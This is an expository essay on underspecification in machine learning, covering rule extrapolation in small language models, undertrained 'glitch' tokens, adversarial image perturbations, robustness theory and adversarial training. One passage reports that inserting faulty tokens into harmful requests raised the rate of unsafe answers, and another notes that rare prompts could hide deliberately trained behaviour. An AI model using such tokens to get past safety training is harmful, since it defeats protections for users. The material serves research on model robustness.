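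Models trained this way learn features that ordinarily trained models do not. One test uses artificial collages with four separate clues to the label, so a method that trains only two models is bound to miss some. Experiments suggest that real images contain far more than two usable features. Some of the models do better outside the training distribution than an ordinarily trained one, including on Camelyon17. The researchers can also combine selected features into a single model.

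Someone still has to choose a model. In the two-weight example, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, have perpendicular gradients and correspond to the two readings of the task. But (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) also fit perfectly and have perpendicular gradients, and both are wrong on the input (1, 0) under either reading. The training data doesn't favour either pair, or either model within a pair. Teney and colleagues therefore require a selection rule from outside the training data, such as labelled examples from the new setting or an expert's judgement about which features are relevant.

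Whoever makes that judgement gains some power over the outcome. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) studied sets of credit-scoring models that had similar overall performance but disagreed about individual applicants. He warns that a lender could choose among these models, or among standard ways of adjusting their probabilities, to get the decisions it wants about particular applicants. Each model would have come from a legitimate training procedure and would pass an audit of overall performance.

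## Language models with the same test loss and different answers

A classifier or a credit-scoring model chooses from a short list of answers, while a language model can continue a prompt in an enormous number of ways. A short calculation shows which continuations the language model's test loss does not determine.

### What next-token loss measures

A language model takes the tokens written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In training, the loss on each token is −ln q, measured in nats, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when q is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when q is 0.01.

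No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. Statisticians call the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest attainable value the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is a sum over all prompts, where a prompt is any string of tokens that a text might begin with:

excess loss = Σ p(prompt) × D(prompt)

Here p(prompt) is the probability that a text from the training distribution begins with that prompt, and D(prompt) measures, in nats, how far the model's next-token probabilities after the prompt are from the true ones. If no text begins with a given prompt, p is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does after it. A held-out test estimates the same sum, so the model's answers to such prompts don't affect its test score either.

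Even unlimited data from the training distribution can't distinguish two models that differ only in their answers to prompts with zero probability under that distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this non-identifiability in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. They argue that it matters in practice because large language models already have training and test losses close to the minimum, so a low loss no longer separates the models people want from the others.

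### Strings that obey two rules

To demonstrate this, they trained a small Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The strings had at most 256 letters, so there were only 128 of them. Every string follows two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b.

The prompt abaa breaks the ordering rule, so no training string begins with it. A model could still follow the counting rule by adding bb, or it could stop immediately or add ten more a's. Its loss would be the same in all three cases.

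The researchers tested all 256 eight-letter prompts, only five of which can begin a valid string (from eight a's down to four a's followed by four b's). On the other 251, the trained model kept the counting rule in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds.

They also trained two kinds of model with an extra loss term for completions of impossible prompts. The extra examples ended with equal numbers of a's and b's in the helpful version, and with one letter too many in the adversarial version. The extra term covered only the completions, so it did not train the models to predict the prompts themselves.

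| Training | Loss on valid strings | Counting rule kept | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The test losses are close but not identical. The gap between the adversarial and helpful models is about twice the largest standard deviation between seeds, and in this table a lower loss goes with better rule-keeping, so the measurements alone don't show that loss and rule-keeping are unrelated. The formula does show this, because changing only the answers to impossible prompts leaves the loss exactly the same. The experiment shows that this also nearly holds for a real network, which uses the same weights for every prompt and can't change its answer to one in complete isolation. Raising rule-keeping from 0 to 83 per cent hardly changed the predictions on valid strings.

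Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7 per cent with the score of an untrained network, which is zero. A model that always stops immediately is a stricter baseline. Because 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's, such a model would keep the counting rule 27.5 per cent of the time without counting anything. All 20 ordinary runs scored higher than that, some only narrowly. Ordinary training therefore produced a tendency to balance the letters, but a weaker one than it appears from the raw percentage.

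### Other network designs

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, repeated the test with four network designs: the Transformer; the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time; the xLSTM, an extended version of the LSTM; and Mamba, a recent alternative to the Transformer. All four kept both rules perfectly on the five possible prompts, and their test losses lay between 0.019 and 0.022. On the impossible prompts, Mamba kept the counting rule in 30 per cent of cases, the LSTM in 38, the xLSTM in 44 and the Transformer in 66. Mamba did hardly better than a model that always stops. The Transformer had the highest loss of the four but kept the counting rule most often, the reverse of the pattern in the table above.

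These figures average the best accuracy reached in each of five runs with different seeds, so they overstate the performance of every design. The standard deviation between seeds was 16 points for the Transformer and 25 for the xLSTM, so much of the outcome depended on the seed and the ranking is uncertain.

The Transformer does not do best on every language. Mészáros and colleagues also used strings of b's followed by an even number of a's. When a prompt broke the ordering rule, the LSTM still ended with an even number of a's every time, while the Transformer did so in 7 per cent of cases. But the Transformer also failed on most prompts that obeyed the ordering rule, even though its loss was 0.039 against the LSTM's 0.037. These failures presumably add little to the loss because the even-number rule matters only when the model predicts whether the string ends, and the average includes many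 easier predictions. Nearly equal losses can therefore hide errors inside the training distribution too.

To explain why a model might keep the counting rule when nothing in the loss rewards it, Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of its training data. It gives each explanation an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Training strings reduce the weight of explanations that predict them badly. But if two explanations agree on every valid string and differ only after impossible prompts, training never changes the ratio of their weights. The learner's initial preference for short programs, an inductive bias, then decides how it answers those prompts.

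Their Transformer's training loosely fits this account. It first learned the simpler rule, to put a's before b's, and later learned to use equal numbers of each. But the account is informal, and no computer can run the ideal learner. The account also doesn't explain why one design follows the counting rule twice as often as another. People don't find that rule obvious either. In a small pilot study, participants who had seen three valid strings followed it less often than the Transformer did.

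### Prompts that are rare but possible

Almost any string might appear on some web page, so a prompt seldom has zero probability in real text. Reizinger and colleagues accept that if every string has nonzero probability, unlimited data would completely determine the model's predictions. They therefore define a weaker notion called ε-non-identifiability. A property of the training distribution is ε-non-identifiable if a model can lack that property and still have an excess loss of at most ε.

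Some arithmetic shows how small ε can be. Suppose that one prediction in a million follows a rare kind of prompt, and that after those prompts the model's probabilities diverge from the true ones by 10 nats. That is a severe error, since a continuation that should be nearly certain gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The average loss rises by only

10⁻⁶ × 10 = 10⁻⁵ nats

In the two-rule experiment, the standard deviation between ordinary runs was about a hundred times larger. Measuring the difference would also require a very large test set. If losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, reducing the sampling error of the average to 10⁻⁵ nats takes 90 billion tokens.

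This limits what a low loss can guarantee, but a trained model may still answer rare prompts correctly. In a training text of ten trillion tokens, an error that affects one prediction in a million occurs ten million times, and each occurrence adds a large loss until training corrects it. A prompt with a probability of 10⁻¹³ would appear about once in the same text.

Reizinger and colleagues apply the weaker notion to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. For instance, a model given "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American" may follow a third name with a nationality. Their proof uses a simplified training distribution in which a randomly changing hidden state generates the words. Xie and colleagues (2022) had shown that a perfect predictor of this distribution learns from examples once the prompt contains enough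 of them.

The proof copies this perfect predictor and changes only its answers to prompts with n examples, making the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the first. The excess loss is then at most

ln(2/(1 − δ)) × cⁿ

where δ sets how far the new answer leads, and c, which is below 1, limits how often a separator between examples appears by chance in exactly the right place. With c = 0.5, twenty examples and a tiny δ, the bound is less than a millionth of a nat. Reversing the answer to a prompt this way costs at most about 0.69 nats, much less than the 10 nats assumed above. For any ε, therefore, some model within ε of the lowest loss gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough.

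The proof shows that such a model exists but gives no reason to expect training to find it. Deployed language models do learn from examples in their prompts, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases. Real text may also help. It contains many lists and tables, so prompts made of examples are probably less rare there than in the proof.

### Identical models that respond differently to fine-tuning

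Two models can have different parameters even if they give the same output for every possible input. Suppose each weight in the earlier two-input model is a product of two numbers, so that the output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. In model A, all four numbers are 1. In model B, u₁ = 10, v₁ = 0.1, and the other two numbers are 1. Both models compute x₁ + x₂.

If both models are now fine-tuned on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 3, gradient descent changes each product uv at a rate proportional to u² + v². This sum is 2 for both products in model A, but 100.01 for the first product in model B. Training in small steps therefore takes model A to the weights (1.5, 1.5) and model B to about (1.98, 1.02). Both now fit the new example, but on the input (0, 1) model A outputs 1.5 and model B outputs about 1.02.

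Reizinger and colleagues call this parameter non-identifiability. To show that it matters for Transformers, they cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. The embedded model and a large model trained in the usual way had the same loss before fine-tuning, but their accuracy on a later task differed by 10 per cent. Testing only a model's outputs before fine-tuning therefore can't reveal everything that determines the result.

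### Tokens that training hardly reached

Some tokens in deployed language models are a simple example of inputs for which training never settled the model's behaviour. Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If the model's training text lacks that string, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model hardly ever sees it in training.

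The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced other such tokens to the page code of an online shop. The token " davidjl" may come from another Reddit user, who wrote 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting (Willison, 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*).

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. Rows for tokens that are not in the text being processed have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero and the gradient update does not change them. Without other updates, the row of a token that never appears in training therefore keeps its random starting values, just as the difference between the weights did in the two-weight model. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks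 parameters slightly at each step. At 0.003 per cent per step, an embedding that receives no other update shrinks to about 5 per cent of its original size in 100,000 steps.

The same token gets a lot of training as an output. The model chooses the next token by scoring every candidate with a second table, and training keeps lowering the score of a token that never comes next, because it is a wrong answer at every position. When asked to repeat the token, the model therefore starts from an almost arbitrary input and has learned never to write the correct output. Some models use one table for both input and output. In those models, training does change the unseen token's row, but the change contains no information about what the token means.

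Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of these tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, many with embeddings close to the average of all embeddings. GPT-3 might produce an evasion or an insult when prompted to repeat one. Many of the tokens also made its answers vary from run to run at settings that should have produced the same answer each time.

The answers also depended on the version of the model. An archived Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), reports that text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, reliably answered "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", while the later text-davinci-003 answered "distribute". The replies were consistent enough for one user to identify related models from them. The versions were trained differently, so this was not a controlled comparison, unlike the comparison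 of the fifty image classifiers. GPT-4 also misread such tokens, and Willison records that it treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched systematically for undertrained tokens. They identified candidates from the traces that missing training leaves in a model's weights, then tested them by prompting the model. Typically, 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary was undertrained. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined 7,895 tokens that caused odd behaviour in seven models and three commercial systems. They found that such tokens tend to cluster in embedding space and used this to build a detector.

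### Whether current models still have them

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that means "people". He found the Abkhaz word by examining the embeddings of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published and which shares most of its vocabulary with GPT-5.

GPT-5's reply was wrong but related in meaning, which suggests that the token had received a little training. The token's embedding was also unusually large, whereas an untrained token's should be small. Finke then asked for translations of Chinese tokens with large embeddings, many of them advertising phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 translated some correctly in all four attempts and others in none. About 936 other tokens had very small embeddings, and Finke concludes that these probably never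 occurred in training. One reader objected that an embedding's size depends on several things, including whether the developers applied weight decay to embeddings.

The most recent survey, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7. It asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 12 and 20 per cent of tokens failed at least one test. A model can miscount the letters of a familiar word, so this doesn't mean that the problem has grown since Land and Bartolo's survey. But of the tokens that failed, at most 29 per cent failed only the counting test, so most caused errors in repetition or spelling.

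Their repair comes close to a controlled experiment, because it changes the tokens but not the text or the model's weights. Most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the researchers replaced each faulty token with others that spell the same text. After a search for the best split, this fixed 85 per cent of the faulty tokens on average. For example, one model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but described the library correctly when the name was split into different tokens. Shorter tokens can make any word easier to spell, so the 85 per cent doesn't measure the effect of undertraining alone.

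Safety also depended on the split. When the researchers inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of them. That fell to 6.1 per cent of the same requests with the repair.

There is little evidence for the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues mention GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on a user's bug report for GPT-6 and a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), for Opus 5. The post describes a short, incomplete prompt of ordinary words that Opus 5 often continued as if it had never had chat training. Some users reproduced this easily, while others failed after dozens of attempts. If the reports are right, they concern a rare prompt and are not evidence of undertrained tokens.

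### Whether broad training text closes the gap

The two-rule language has only 128 strings, and modern training text is far broader, which is a good reason not to apply the zero-probability argument directly to a commercial model. Most prompts that users type resemble something in the training text, and adding more text reduces the share that do not.

Even a very large training text may leave out some single tokens, the shortest possible prompts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training text of "trillions of tokens". If we take this to be ten trillion, each token appears about 50 million times on average. But some tokens are vastly more common than others, and the 936 tokens with very small embeddings, nearly half a per cent of the vocabulary, may never have appeared at all. Training text covers longer prompts far more thinly, as the earlier count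 of twenty-token strings showed.

Developers can remove undertrained tokens from the vocabulary once they know about them. For longer prompts, training on broader text makes ordinary users less likely to enter one that leaves the model's behaviour poorly constrained, but someone can still deliberately choose such a prompt, however rare it is. The average loss also wouldn't reveal whether someone had deliberately trained the model to behave differently after a rare prompt.

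## Images changed by amounts too small to see

Researchers learned to make image classifiers fail by choosing the input years before chat models existed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with images that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for the smallest alteration that would make it give a wrong answer of their choosing. If x lists the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, f is the classifier and l is the wrong label, they wanted the change r that

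minimizes ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. They could only approximate the smallest r, but they found one that was hard to see for every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled every one of them an ostrich.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than alterations chosen to cause errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, chosen alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet 51 per cent were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the harmful images lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never include one,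 although nearly every test image has one close by.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that the pockets are not tiny, because when they increased an alteration in a single direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of sizes. They could also find a harmful direction in one step. They calculated how the loss depends on each pixel value, then moved every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. This change is visible, but people still read the digits easily.

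### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a sum. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, all the small effects push the score the same way. With n values and weights of average size m, the score moves by

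ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a logistic regression classifier has a typical weight of 0.01, and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that lowers the score for the right answer. The score falls by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9, which is enough to reduce confidence in the right answer from 95 per cent to 5 per cent. If each value instead moves up or down at random, the effects nearly cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.015. The effect of a chosen alteration grows in proportion to the number of values, while that of random noise grows only with the square root of that number, so large images are especially vulnerable.

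Such alterations work almost perfectly on linear models. A logistic regression that misclassified 1.6 per cent of threes and sevens got 99 per cent wrong after the images were altered. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are also vulnerable because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. For comparison, they tested a type of network that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent.

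*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on networks made of many linear pieces. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network's output bent more often along the path between them than along paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does refute the strict version, but the small effects can still add up across many pieces if most of them push the same way.

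More importantly, the explanation leaves out why training produces weights that let many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. A classifier whose weights were close to zero for most combinations of pixels would not have this weakness.

### Directions in which photographs do not vary

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs vary a lot in some directions (combinations of pixel changes) and hardly at all in others. Training can't determine a model's response to a change that its training images never show, just as it didn't change the difference between the weights in the two-weight example. Teney and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as an extreme case of out-of-distribution inputs.

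Suppose that each of the 150,528 weights in the linear classifier starts at either +0.01 or −0.01, at random, and that the training images vary in only 1,000 directions. Gradient descent changes the weights only along those directions and leaves their starting components in all the others. An attacker who knows these unchanged components can move the score by about 5.9 without changing any pixel value by more than 1/255. The same alteration typically moves the score of a second classifier, trained from another seed, by only about 0.015, because its unchanged components have unrelated signs.

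The random-feature analysis by D'Amour and colleagues, in which a small shift roughly tripled one network's error but hardly affected an equally accurate one, reaches a similar result for networks with a random hidden layer. Each network computes

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

where W is the table of random weights, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and θ contains the weights that training adjusts. The inputs are random points in d dimensions, and the target is a linear function of them. The formulas describe the limit in which the number of hidden units, the number of examples and d all grow together in fixed proportions, but simulations with only 80 input dimensions agree with them.

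Unlike photographs, the inputs in this analysis vary equally in every direction. The freedom therefore comes from the random hidden units, which determine how the fitted function bends between and beyond the examples, and not from directions missing from the data. The analysis also measures average error when all inputs are shifted in the same way, whereas attackers usually compute a separate alteration for each image. Both calculations imply that if chance fixed the harmful direction, an alteration made for one network should be almost harmless to another. We can check this prediction on real networks.

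### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the harmful directions come from the data. It defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x, scaled to mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature correlates positively with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an adversary alters each image, within a small limit, to lower the average as much as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

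To find out whether such features exist in real images, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they picked another class, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

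| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures right. When the targets are random, what a person sees in a picture is almost unrelated to its label, although visible features can still give a little information about it. In the bottom row, the visible features are misleading. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shapes will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the changes too small to see.

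This result implies that at least some of the alterations contain patterns that occur in real pictures of cats, because learning to respond to a pattern that never appears in natural images couldn't help a network classify them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harmful directions are always ones in which photographs don't vary.

In a reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant network remained informative. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way became fairly resistant. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

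Other researchers accept the experiment but disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary visual features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) considers whether the patterns are artefacts of the dataset, unconnected to anything visible, or small fragments of visible features, such as a fine texture that belongs to a larger shape. It argues for a close connection with visible features, which would make the patterns less strange than they look when an attacker isolates them.

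### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

One might suspect that networks are fragile because they have so many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove something close to the opposite. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change in its input. For a model with p parameters that fits n examples of dimension d, they show that with high probability

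L ≥ (g/σ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the part that no function of the input can predict, and g is the amount by which the model's training error falls below σ². A model with only about n parameters can fit the examples, but its Lipschitz constant must then be at least on the order of √d. To keep the constant small, it needs about n·d parameters. That number is also sufficient, since one can place a smooth bump at each example, which takes d numbers for its position and one for its height.

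The proof relies on a property of many high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry, under which any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost every input. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. A slowly changing function can't be near +1 at many inputs and near −1 at many others, so the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

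The theorem assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry (or is a mixture of distributions that do), that the labels are noisy, and that the model's output depends smoothly on parameters that are not extremely large. Without noise, even a small family might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for arbitrary input distributions the guaranteed minimum falls to about √(n/p), so roughly n parameters may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke state their main result for squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends it to the usual classification losses.

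Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent once networks trained to resist attack had around 200,000 parameters. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters, 5 to 50 times as many as in the experiments. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative.

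The theorem undermines the belief that large size causes the weakness, but it gives only a lower limit on fragility. Large models can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't ensure that training will find a smooth one. It also can't be the whole explanation, because models that don't fit their data closely are vulnerable too. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear digit classifier with 7,850 parameters that got 6.7 per cent of its own training examples wrong. Alterations averaging 0.062 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Doing the same to a network with about 25 times as many parameters and no training errors took alterations averaging 0.065 per pixel.

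### Attacks that work on other models

If leftover starting weights or random features were the main cause, alterations made for one network would hardly affect another. Szegedy and colleagues expected roughly this, and the result surprised them. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. A and B had different designs and learned from the first half, while C had A's design and learned from the second half. The table gives the percentage of altered test images that each network got wrong.

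| Alteration | Typical size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.06 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Made for B | 0.06 | 6.3 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Made for C | 0.06 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

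The smallest alterations transfer poorly between networks. Each one barely moves an image across the boundary between two classes in the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie a little further away. Enlarging the alterations in the same direction made them transfer much better, even between networks that had no training images in common. The directions that cause misclassification are therefore largely the same across networks, but the distance an image has to move differs.

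Goodfellow and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether the harmful direction depends on chance, because their networks differed only in their random seed. They trained twelve on MNIST and had the group classify digits jointly. Alterations aimed at the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1 per cent, and alterations aimed at a single member still produced 87.9 per cent. If the harmful direction had depended on the seed, an alteration aimed at one member would have barely affected the other eleven, which would have outvoted it. The test used the large, visible alterations of 0.25, so it doesn't show that the smallest ones transfer equally well.

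Different models also tend to make the same mistake. When an alteration fooled both a deep network and a simple linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that both models resemble the linear classifier that best fits the data, and that this classifier's weights change little from one training set to another.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, models agree because they learn the same imperceptible patterns. To test this, they trained five network designs on pictures that had been altered using a ResNet-50 and relabelled. When they trained the same designs normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the relabelled pictures, as one would expect if those designs rely on the same patterns as the ResNet-50.

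The random-feature analysis predicted the reverse, probably because its hidden layer stays random. Real networks train their hidden layers too, so the data can push networks with different seeds towards similar features.

Some alterations depend on the particular model. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and found that a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights, and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. Someone with full access to a model can look for either kind, while someone without access has to rely on alterations that transfer.

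The random seed therefore seems to determine less than the random-feature analysis would suggest. It influences the exact position of a network's boundaries and gives the network some weaknesses of its own, but networks with different seeds share most of their strongest weaknesses. The shared weaknesses must come from the data, a shared inductive bias, or both. We can't determine which from transfer alone, but the relabelled pictures are evidence that the data contribute.

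If the imperceptible patterns carry information that visible features lack, the most accurate possible model has to use them, and its weakness comes from a structural conflict between accuracy and robustness. D'Amour and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as an example of this conflict. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe an underspecified artificial task, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one of them is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces the same fragile classifier every time because of an inductive bias.

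### Training on altered images

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, gives the model a requirement that ordinary training leaves out. Instead of minimizing the loss on each image x with label y, it minimizes the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a limit ε:

average over examples of max L(f(x + r), y), where no value in r exceeds ε

At each step, the computer alters the training images to make the current model fail, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Each example therefore constrains the model's answers throughout a small box of images around it. In the two-weight example, this would rule out weights such as (101, −100) but would still allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally insensitive to small changes.

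When Goodfellow and colleagues included attacked images in training on MNIST, the error rate on their one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise, because random noise almost never changes an image in a direction that causes errors. The network trained on attacked images remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4 per cent when it misclassified attacked digits.

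Modern versions of adversarial training search for the worst alteration in about ten steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. Researchers usually test the trained model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under these attacks. The change to each pixel value is usually limited to 8/255 of its range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

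Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 models on the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust models in each category were:

| Test set | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

These were still the highest scores on the leaderboard in July 2026, although the newest model on it dates from 2024. Smaller networks score much lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested defences published in 2025 and 2026 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, where they scored about 50 per cent under the strongest attacks.

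Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared models of the same design. The robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, where he could match 41 models exactly. This gap is consistent with a structural conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unattacked pictures also rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024, so at least part of the early loss came from the models and methods of the time. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

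Larger models and more data improve robustness, as the law of robustness suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and reached a robust accuracy of about 74 per cent. From the trend, they predict that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent however much computing power developers use. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

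In a small study, people also got only about 90 per cent of the attacked pictures right. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the other 10 per cent no longer fitted their original labels, because the attack had changed what they appeared to show. The added requirement that the model keep its original answer is wrong for those pictures, because a person would change theirs.

The requirement also applies only inside the box. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, and a familiar object in an unusual setting may not resemble any training image. High robust accuracy therefore does not show that a model will classify either kind of image correctly.

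## A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

The classifiers and language models discussed so far learned from examples collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent produces its own examples. At each step it observes a situation, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. The training data therefore include only the situations that the agent's own play reaches.

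### A coin that always lay on the right

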